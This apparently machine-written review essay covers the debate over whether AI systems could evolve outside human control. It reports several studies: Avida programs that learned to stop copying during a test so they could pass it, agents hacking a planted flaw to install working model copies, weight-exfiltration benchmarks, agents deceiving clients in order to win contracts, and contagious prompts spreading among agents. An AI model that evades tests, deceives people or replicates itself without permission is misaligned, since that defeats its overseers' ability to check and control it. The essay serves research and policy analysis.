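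### Evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that this condition may soon hold. They say evolution could act on a system's components, learning rules and deployment conditions. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. This is much the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. They expect ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, because even very simple self-copying programs have produced such behaviour in experiments.

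The important disagreement is over whether breeders can stay in control. Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait affects whether people can control the cow or the maize. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which does affect control, because a system that is better at programming and persuasion may also be better at getting around the people in charge of it. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, its summary of the paper, Szathmáry's institute (the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research) goes further and predicts that selection for intelligence will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

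The claim about ability is much easier to defend than the claim about probability. Boudry replies that people have spent decades improving chess programs, which now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. But getting better at chess does not make a program better at anything that would help it escape. A system that is good at breaking into computers would be a fairer comparison. Even if such a system had no inclination to escape, its owner might tell it to, and the skill would then matter a great deal.

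Müller and colleagues also expect AI to evolve faster than living things, because AI systems can pass on what they have learned and could improve by design rather than by chance mutation. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks describes one of their examples in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*. A language model could predict what function it needs to survive and copy itself, find existing code that performs it, and add that code to itself. Brooks compares this to bacteria that become resistant by copying genes from very different lineages. Boudry and Friederich cite horizontal borrowing and directed variation as reasons to doubt the comparison with natural selection, but in this example both would help a self-copying system adapt.

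None of this requires AI to be smarter than people. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it manipulates the behaviour of the mammals it infects. Müller and colleagues add that AI systems and humans depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later take resources that people need to live. This follows only if nothing else stops the system's growth first.

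They propose to restrict replication, to treat model variants as genetic material, and to change the selection pressures so that they do not favour deception. Above all, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, human control of AI reproduction must be centralised, absolute and complete. It is hard to see how anyone could meet that standard now, because people all over the world have downloaded open-weight models and no authority can recall the copies.

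### The exchange in PNAS

In his PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but disputed how close it was. He had already argued this at greater length in essays, including *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, shows where the two sides differ. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem scenario, because the search is open-ended and improves the system's own ability to program. Boudry points out that whether an agent produces offspring depends mainly on how well it does on two sets of programming problems that people chose. So people still control reproduction, but they no longer produce the variation, and how well they control reproduction depends on how good the tests are.

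In their reply, Müller and colleagues concentrate on the tests. As AI systems become more complex, breeders will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, or phenotype, and testing of that kind can miss rare catastrophic failures. Some simple statistics show how serious this limitation is. Suppose a developer runs *n* independent tests and sees no catastrophic failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

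*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 10,000. If people used the system a million times a day, that would mean 300 failures a day. The developer would need about three million clean tests to show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, and even those would prove little if real use differed from the tests.

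In *What Does AI Want?*, a rejoinder published on his own site, Boudry accepts that breeders will see only outward behaviour and that this carries some risk. But he thinks the same was true of all domestication until recently. For thousands of years people bred dogs without knowing anything about genes.

Dogs show that breeders can reliably produce gentle animals without understanding how the animals work, but they are a poor guide to rare failures. A dog that unexpectedly turns on its owner hurts one person or a few, and other dogs don't have exactly the same brain. But copies of an AI model have the same weights, so one unusual situation could trigger the same failure in thousands of them at once. Crops are a better comparison, because farmers plant large numbers of similar plants. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that breeders' potatoes often turned out poisonous when a dormant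 gene became active again. Breeding by trial and error works well when people can survive the errors and learn from them, as a village could with one bad variety of potato.

The two sides also disagree about precaution. Müller and colleagues cite the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They go much further than the declaration, arguing that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

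Boudry objects that precaution harms people too. He blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, because countries burned fossil fuels instead. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several governments suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although by his account the vaccine prevented more clots than it caused. He concedes that a risk of catastrophe may deserve special treatment, but he doubts that expertise in machine learning is enough to judge whether AI systems would have goals of their own.

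His examples count against a rule based only on the worst case, since such a rule leaves out the downsides of acting and the probability of the harm. They count for less against the Rio Declaration, which calls for cost-effective measures. The dispute also matters less in practice because Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, and society would lose very little from such a ban. The two sides would have more to argue about over a proposal to ban publishing model weights, because that would deprive many people of useful tools.

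Müller and colleagues also cite deception by current models and experiments in which models copied themselves. Boudry regards the deception as imitation of human writing.

The last point was about an analogy in the original paper, which had asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching for AI. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that wild selection had shaped for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues answered that they had meant that people already knew how new diseases pass from animals to humans, and that stricter regulation could have constrained every route. Boudry doubts that anyone knew every route.

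His point about history suggests that a newly escaped AI system would be badly prepared for life without people. The evidence from feral organisms is mixed. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in the wild, but many have done so anyway. A reader of Boudry's essay said that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that humans bred. An escaped AI system might likewise keep some of its docility at first, but how long it did so would depend on whether docility helped or hindered its copying.

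### Pests and imperfect control

Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, through accident or malice. He also accepts Müller and colleagues' warning that imperfect control will favour the systems best at evading it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

The warning is correct, but it does not mean that imperfect control must fail. In a hypothetical case, a million copies of an AI system have escaped, along with 100 copies of a variant that is harder to detect. Every week defenders delete 99 percent of the ordinary copies and half of the evasive ones, and each survivor then makes two more copies. The ordinary copies shrink to 3 percent of their number each week (0.01 × 3), while the evasive ones grow by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). After four weeks, about one ordinary copy and 500 evasive ones are left, and the defenders appear to have won. About 19 weeks later, there are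 again more than a million copies, nearly all of them evasive.

Now suppose that the defenders can delete 70 percent of the evasive copies. Each week's number is then 0.9 times the last (0.3 × 3), and the evasive variant dies out too. In general, if each survivor turns into *k* copies, a variant declines as long as defenders delete more than

1 − 1 ÷ *k*

of its copies in each round. With *k* = 3, this is two thirds. Control still favours the evasive variant over the ordinary one, but both are disappearing. Vaccination against smallpox never reached everybody, and it eradicated the disease. The danger is that a still more evasive variant appears before the last copies are gone, and this becomes more likely the more copies there are and the longer the effort takes.

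Farmers have sometimes had better results by containing a pest than by trying to eradicate it. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* reports a widespread belief in agriculture that chemicals stay effective longer when used this way. Containment can work because surviving susceptible pests compete with resistant ones. It is doubtful that this would work for AI. Ordinary copies would hold back evasive ones only if the two competed for the same few computers, and defenders would have to leave some escaped systems running.

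Boudry expects an arms race without a final winner. Hackers and antivirus companies have been in one for decades, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. In his rejoinder, he adds that viruses often become less lethal over time. This trend is not reliable when people are fighting the virus. *Epidemiological and evolutionary consequences of periodicity in treatment coverage* cites evidence and theory that imperfect treatments can cause selection on how easily a disease spreads and how much harm it does.

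The comparison with parasites has a further problem. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, but an AI system that lived on computers would need people only while they supplied the electricity and repairs. After that it would be more like a competitor. Boudry mentions that humans, as competitors, wiped out many large animal species in the late Pleistocene. He answers that those animals were no match for humans, whereas feral AI would face well-behaved AI on our side. That is a reasonable hope, but it makes our safety depend on the well-behaved systems remaining capable and loyal. Extinction is also too high a bar for serious harm, since antibiotic-resistant bacteria kill more than a million people a year without coming close to wiping out humanity.

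### When the breeders want the wrong things

Even complete human control over copying would not protect the public from the people in control. Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems go through several stages of selection. A developer may select for docility, but afterwards a social media platform may select for engagement and a criminal for the ability to evade filters. Boudry agrees that this could do harm, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be as addictive as possible, but he attributes the harm to human motives, not blind evolution. He also thinks that having many breeders makes AI less likely to converge on any single type, such as a selfish one, just as thousands of dog breeders with different tastes have produced very different dogs.

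The first part of this answer is partly a dispute about the word "selfish". An addictive chatbot is selfish in Hendrycks's sense, because it spreads at its users' expense, but not in Boudry's, because it has no interests. Selection by a company still differs from selection among feral programs. A company can decide to stop selecting for addictiveness, and a government can force it to stop, but nobody can give such an order to a population of feral programs.

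Variety among breeders protects the public only if the breeders want different things. Companies in the same market tend to share the goal of keeping their customers.

The division between breeding and blind selection also leaves out a case that Darwin discussed. Besides methodical selection, in which a breeder tries to produce a particular type of animal, he described unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without intending to. Much of the selection by AI users is probably unconscious in this sense. Suppose people keep the companion chatbots they would miss and cancel the rest. If developers build new chatbots from the survivors, people will find chatbots harder and harder to switch off. No user or developer chose that trait and no chatbot wants to survive, but the result resembles self-preservation. Boudry and Friederich's argument does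 not rule this out, because all these chatbots are domesticated.

### Measuring the danger

If the difference between breeding and feral evolution matters so much, regulators need a way to tell when a system is moving from one to the other. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that regulators check for five properties. The table applies these to the firm described earlier, which revises its customer-service prompts every week, and to a hypothetical agent that rents servers and installs edited copies of itself.

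| Property | Weekly prompt revision | Agent that rents servers |
|---|---|---|
| Makes new copies by itself | No, the firm does | Yes |
| Passes on prompts, memories, tools or code | Yes | Yes |
| Has a source of variation | Yes | Yes |
| Faces selection pressure | Yes, from complaint figures | Yes, from costs and attempts at removal |
| Has access to outside systems | Limited to the firm's own | Yes |

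The firm's prompts have three of the five properties and can evolve, but only the agent could keep evolving after everyone wanted it to stop. Simply counting the properties would therefore be misleading, and independent copying deserves much more weight than the rest.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, merged models and so on. The conditions for release would include that the agent does not acquire cloud computing on its own or deploy itself unsupervised, and that its shutdown is tested in unfamiliar conditions. These rules are sensible, but a developer either follows each one or doesn't, and none measures how close a system has come to evolving on its own. A natural threshold could be the average number of working copies that each copy makes before someone removes it, since an escaped population grows when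 that number is above one and shrinks when it is below.

### Humans and AI as one unit

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that humans and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection acts on them as a unit. Everyone else in this debate treats the two as separate parties. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares such a union to the ancient merger of two microbes that produced the complex cells of animals and plants.

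*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes changes in how information passes between generations from changes that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. For selection to act on pairings of humans and AI, the pairings themselves would have to meet Lewontin's conditions, and close cooperation alone would not be enough. They could meet them if, for example, families used different AI systems, some pairings led to more children than others, and parents handed their family's system down.

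Such selection would be very slow, because a human generation takes decades. Developers replace AI models within months, so selection on the AI systems alone could change them many times over before selection on the pairings had much effect. A merger also might not be good for both partners. One of the two ancient microbes became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy and can no longer live outside it.

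## What has evolved when programs were put under selection

The dispute so far rests largely on comparisons with dogs, crops and microbes, but researchers have also put software under selection and recorded what evolved. In the oldest of these experiments, the programs copied themselves but were far simpler than any modern AI. Most of the recent experiments use language models, which are AIs that read and write text, but software controlled by the experimenters does the copying.

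### Parasites and cheats in simple programs

In 1990 the biologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer full of short programs that copied themselves. Ray wrote the first program by hand, and its descendants competed for processor time and memory, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes. Tierra deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. Its copying was unreliable, so offspring often differed from their parents.

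*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that a complex ecology appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing, though Ray had expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened. Some programs had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. These parasites were shorter than their hosts, so they took less work to copy. Other programs became immune because their code no longer matched the parasites', and new parasites then got around the immunity. "Hyper-parasites" captured a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves.

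Parasitism evolved in Tierra although nobody programmed it, and Müller and colleagues have this kind of result in mind when they predict cheating and parasitism among feral AI systems. But Ray built both self-copying and scarcity into Tierra. The experiment shows what can evolve under those two conditions, but not whether AI systems will ever meet them.

A later system, Avida, gives its programs extra running time when they carry out certain calculations, so programs that do the calculations copy themselves faster. To study how such programs cope with high mutation rates, the computer scientist Charles Ofria needed to keep them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a program mutated, his software paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

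Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received them. These programs seemed not to copy at all during the test but copied faster than their ancestors outside it. Ofria then varied the inputs, which helped, but programs evolved that did the useful calculations only some of the time. A program that did them half the time had an even chance of passing, and because Ofria tested only new mutants, a lineage that passed once could spread. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that was about to outpace its ancestors.

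Boudry and Friederich argued that a system would deliberately subvert its own breeding only if it already cared about its survival, but Ofria's programs got around his test without caring about anything. The case also suggests watching how systems behave in actual use instead of relying on a separate test. It doesn't show how common such evasion is, because Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and published the best of the 90 submissions they received.

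### Copying that nobody programmed

Ray's system and Avida both start with a program that can already copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether self-copying programs could arise from random ones. Their simulation starts with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 characters in a minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible characters are commands. In each round, the simulation joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair for a limited number of steps and splits it again. A program can overwrite itself or its partner. The simulation never scores, adds or removes programs.

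In about 40 percent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Most of these copiers must have arisen during the run, as programs rewrote one another, rather than by chance in the starting strings. In 1,000 runs stopped after 128 rounds, copiers had taken over in only three. A single hand-written copier, planted at the start, took over within 128 rounds in 22 percent of runs. If natural copiers spread about as well as the planted one, roughly 14 soups in 1,000 had one near the start (3 ÷ 0.22), far fewer than the 400 in which copiers eventually took over. Copiers arose about as often with random mutation switched off.

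When a program copies itself in a soup of fixed size, each copy overwrites something else, so programs automatically compete for space. In a version where programs could interact only with near neighbours, different copiers coexisted and competed for territory.

Whether copiers arise depends heavily on the programming language. The researchers saw none arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although copiers they wrote by hand spread readily once introduced. The shortest SUBLEQ copier they could write was 60 characters long, which may be too long to arise by chance. A modern language model is many millions of times longer, so it is unlikely to start copying itself through random overwriting. If language models come to copy themselves, it will be because they can already write code and operate computers.

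*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) used language models small enough to retrain in every generation. When prompted, each model writes out its genome, a program that trains a new model to write out the same program. Mistakes in the writing are the mutations. Hintze gave each of 100 models the same amount of computing power. Models that needed less of it to train had more left over for offspring, and models that copied accurately had more offspring that worked. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 percent.

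In an earlier version, Hintze chose parents by copying speed alone. A mutant that barely trained its offspring filled 99 of the 100 parent places, and the population died out in the next generation because the offspring could not copy themselves. Selecting for the wrong measure can therefore destroy the ability to copy, which selection depends on.

Hintze also followed single lines of descent that carried material that did not affect their success. One genome contained 100 facts, and the model could answer a question about each. After 300 steps, copying errors had altered 26 of the facts, and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly. If AI systems copied themselves imperfectly, a safety habit that did not affect copying might gradually disappear in the same way, without any selection against it.

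These models had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights, while leading models have billions or more. A full-size model would more likely spread by having its file copied, and exact copies neither degrade nor evolve. Hintze points out that selection tends to make copying more accurate, which could stop a self-copying model from evolving.

### Twenty agents in a market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues put agents much closer to commercial AI systems under selection. The agents all ran on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. Each round, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units of play money for any answer, right or wrong.

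In the accuracy market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer. In the token market, they lost nothing for mistakes but paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Every agent started with 1,000 units, and software removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude reword that agent's prompt. The rewording instructions called for variation but did not mention what the market rewarded. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and did not know that they could go bankrupt, so none of them could plan to survive.

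The rules made selection severe. In the accuracy market, an agent went bankrupt if its first three answers were wrong. In the token market, an agent made a profit only if it wrote fewer than 100 tokens per answer. The first agents wrote about 310 on average, enough to bankrupt them in the fifth round.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition without money. In each round, software removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen prompts. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

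| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral condition | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although correct answers earned as much as wrong ones. It fell because accuracy and token use are correlated traits, meaning that they tend to vary together. A model that writes out its working uses more tokens and makes fewer mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Prompts in the token market came to include lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Agents with those prompts saved money but got the arithmetic wrong.

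Selection on one trait also changes traits correlated with it, because the Price equation counts any trait that accompanies copying, whether or not it causes the copying. A breeder who keeps only the largest dogs will also get dogs with larger paws. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already knew that models do it better when they show their working. Links that nobody has noticed are more dangerous. Pilgrim and colleagues give the example of models that behaved badly in unrelated situations after developers trained them to write insecure code.

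### Why the neutral condition matters

In the neutral condition, being good at arithmetic gave an agent no advantage, yet accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, so it could be chance. Claude may also tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewords them, and elaborate prompts may lead to more careful working. In the Price equation, such an effect belongs to the second term, which measures the change between a system and its copies.

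The accuracy market seems to have raised accuracy by 57 percentage points, but it finished only 27 points above the neutral condition. The token market seems to have lowered accuracy by 27 points, but it finished 57 points below the neutral condition. Taken at face value, the comparison with the neutral condition shows that the harmful effect of selection was about twice as large as the beneficial one. However, it understates the accuracy market's benefit a little, because that market replaced fewer than one agent per round on average, which gave any bias in the rewording less chance to build up.

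Agents that collect payment for useless answers are selfish in Hendrycks's sense. They are also domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because people wrote the rules of the market and could change them. Judging by the final averages, agents in the accuracy market wrote 283 more tokens per answer than those in the token market and were right 84 percentage points more often. By a rough calculation, careful agents would have done better in the token market if a right answer had earned about 340 units more than a wrong one (283 ÷ 0.84). A customer who checked the answers could offer such a bonus. The result is more worrying for work that customers cannot or do not check.

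The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the researchers adjusted some of the settings in a pilot. It also did not measure self-preservation. The agents could not resist removal, copy themselves or take anything from one another. They competed only in that software replaced bankrupt agents with versions of the most profitable ones.

### Cooperation across generations

Agents can also become more generous under selection. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a game in which one player gives some of its resources to another, which receives twice that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each player does better in the short run by giving nothing. No two players met twice, though a donor could see how generous the recipient had been in the previous round. After 12 rounds, the richest six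 agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote modified versions. Each run lasted ten generations.

Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative on average, groups of GPT-4o agents became slightly less so, and groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed little lasting change. Even for Claude, the outcome depended on how much the first generation gave away. First-generation agents gave an average of between 50 and 54 percent of their resources in the three runs where cooperation grew, and 44 and 47 percent in the two where it failed.

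In this experiment, as in Pilgrim's, selection acted on a population. It favoured agents that were individually rich in every group, yet the groups evolved in different directions. This counts against the idea that competition for resources makes agents ruthless regardless of their initial character.

It is harder to say how much of the change selection caused. The agents were told to maximise their resources and that the best half would survive, so they could plan for this. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read. This suggests a bias towards generosity in how Claude rewrites strategies, and Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral condition to measure that bias.

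### When a single system adapts

Competition can also change behaviour without a population of competing systems, because a single system can learn what wins. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win approval from a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, 20 simulated people said which they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model further on the winner. They were selecting among messages from a single network, whose weights changed with training.

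Another AI model then checked the messages and found that harmful content had increased in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. Some of the relative increases were large, but the absolute increases were modest. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189 percent, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent, and disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. These figures come from the version of the training in which the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

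The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons. Sellers would therefore have a reason to use such training. But El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the harm came from the audience's preferences.

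In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents revise their own instructions after reviewing a session of bidding for contracts. Two agents, each with a private profile of its real abilities, bid for a contract, and a client chose between them based on their claims. An auditor with access to the profiles counted the false claims. In the condition where nobody had given the agents permission to deceive, six leading models of 2025 won between 2 and 10 percent of contracts before the revision and between 20 and 48 percent after it. The share of turns containing a deception rose for all six, and for GPT-5 it went from 64 to 78 percent.

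This is weaker evidence for evolved deception than the paper's title suggests. Before revising their instructions, the agents already made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of sessions, so the experiment shows existing deception becoming more frequent. Each agent also revised its instructions only once. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. Testing that would require a population in which honest and deceptive agents competed over many generations.

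The researchers' most useful finding is about how well strategies transfer. They took instructions that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Qwen won every contract with instructions from a revision that encouraged deception, but only 67 percent with instructions from one that encouraged honesty. If agents copied instructions from one another, a strategy that worked in almost every scenario would have an advantage.

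### Chatbot personas that spread through users

Outside the laboratory, the closest thing to self-spreading AI behaviour may be a wave of chatbot personas in 2025. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) describes chatbots, mostly ChatGPT running the GPT-4o model, that took on mystical personas, talked about spirals and claimed to be conscious. Their users then posted on Reddit on the personas' behalf. Some shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others shared "spores", which record a particular persona so people can restore it later, sometimes on another company's model.

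Selection could act on these seeds. They differ, people copy and alter them, and a seed whose persona urged users to post more seeds would spread more widely. Lewontin's conditions could hold even if people did all the copying.

Lopez gives reasonable evidence that such personas exist but little evidence that they evolved. Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, but found few transcripts of the original conversations and did not draw a systematic sample. Lopez also tried a few seeds, which produced the right sort of persona about half the time. This is evidence that seeds work, but it does not show that the more contagious ones displaced the rest. Cases multiplied at the start of April 2025, days after a ChatGPT update that Lopez considers the main cause. The timing suggests a simpler explanation than evolution, since an update can make thousands of chatbots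 behave alike without any of them inheriting anything from another.

A follow-up post, *Persona Parasitology*, notes that earlier descriptions of personas as parasites made few predictions, and considers what the comparison predicts. One testable prediction is that seeds that spread well should replace those that spread badly, and the dates of public posts might be enough to check it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has better data on individual conversations because it uses users' chat logs, in which AI sentience is a recurring theme. But tracing a persona from one user to another would require records that link their conversations.

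In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments in which they placed one agent, prompted to promote a cause such as whale welfare or AI supremacy, among five ordinary agents working on a software project. They had bred these prompts to be contagious by having an AI model reword a pool of them over successive generations and scoring how well each one spread. An ordinary agent counted as infected if, at the end, the notes in its memory file clearly advocated the cause.

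Harmful causes spread less easily than those the researchers considered benign. AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. A brief warning in the agents' system prompts stopped nearly all the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

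The bred prompts tended to develop the same style whatever cause they promoted, with much talk of consciousness, persistence and "resonance". This style strikingly resembles that of Lopez's personas, and such language may be good at spreading. But the researchers had told the rewording model that it was trying to create a spreadable belief, so the style may have come from what that model associates with contagious ideas rather than from selection. A neutral condition would help to separate the effects of rewording and selection here as well.

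### Which of the three traits have evolved

**Replication** has arisen from scratch only in very short programs. Selection made it more accurate in Hintze's tiny language models, but a much larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had written their initial copying method. In the experiments with full-size language models, the experimenters' software created the new agents. The agents in *Mind Viruses* passed text to one another but did not copy themselves.

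**Competition for resources** has evolved furthest in Tierra, where programs developed new ways to exploit their neighbours. There is no comparable result for language models. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to gather resources, and some groups became more generous under selection. Agents in survival simulations hoard and attack one another, but *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) attributes this to what the models learned in training, not to evolution during the simulation.

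The nearest example of **self-preservation** is in Avida, where programs escaped deletion by halting their copying during a test. They did not resist deletion in any other way, but this behaviour evolved because it kept their lineages alive. In the selection experiments with language models, agents could avoid removal only by doing well at what the experiment rewarded. Vallinder and Hughes's agents were told that the richest half would survive, but they were also instructed to gather resources, so the results cannot show whether they were trying to survive. We can therefore learn very little from these experiments about whether self-preservation would evolve. Researchers could easily give the agents in Pilgrim's market a more direct way to avoid removal. Agents could spend some tokens to include a request to stay in operation, and the software could grant half of the requests when an agent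 went bankrupt. If requests became more common than in a neutral condition where they had no effect, selection would have produced a simple form of self-preservation in a language model agent.

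## Whether AI systems can copy themselves and evolve outside human control

In the selection experiments with full-size language models, the researchers' own software made every new agent. Feral AI systems would have to make new agents themselves, which takes several abilities: copying themselves when told to, copying themselves when nobody has told them to, keeping the copies running without human support, and producing copies that differ in ways selection could act on. Researchers have shown copying on instruction many times, but there is much less evidence for the other abilities.

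### Copying on instruction

Much of this research builds on the idea of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) uses the term for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges. "Adaptation" here means that the agent can deal with problems it has not met before, so it does not imply evolution. The researchers gave four simple agents 12 tasks relevant to ARA, and the agents completed only the easiest ones. The researchers warned that these results could not rule out ARA in the next generation of models.

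*RepliBench*, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, divides self-replication into four domains. An agent has to obtain resources, get a model's weights out of its developer's systems (exfiltration), set up a copy on other computers, and keep that copy running for a long time. The tests contain 86 tasks in 20 families. The best of five leading models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 families, and on nine when the researchers used only the hardest variants.

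Those scores give the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 7 percent of attempts scores 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 percent. This standard is fair if the agent can keep trying unnoticed, but generous if a failed attempt raises an alarm. The models struggled to pass companies' identity checks for new customers and to set up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that they were improving rapidly.

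Passing many separate tests does not show that an agent can replicate itself from start to finish. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process, though in an easy form. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they told agents to replicate themselves and then left them alone. An agent running on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials, and one running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in nine. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to 32 systems. Eleven copied themselves, including some that were small enough to run on a personal computer, with as few as 14 billion weights.

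The post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* criticizes the 2024 paper's statistics. With only ten trials, five successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 20 to 80 percent. The set-up is a bigger problem. The agents already had access to the place where the copy was to go, so they mainly had to find some files, copy them and start a program, which an ordinary script can do. Unlike a script, the agents worked out the steps themselves, but they did not have to obtain a computer that nobody had given them.

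Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) added that missing part in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Their group, Palisade Research, told agents to break into a second computer and install a working copy of a model there, along with the prompt and software that turn it into an agent. The researchers had planted a security flaw in the second computer. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

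| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
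| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure skill at the task, and in the Claude family the success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in the nine months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. Comparisons between families are rougher, because the Qwen agents handed the copying to a helper agent and many of their runs failed at that step.

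The success rates also leave out refusals. Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's success rate from 33 percent to 15 percent. The lower figure is a better guide to what a casual user would get. A determined attacker would probably get closer to the higher one, because refusals depended on how the researchers worded the request, and anyone with a model's weights can train its refusals away.

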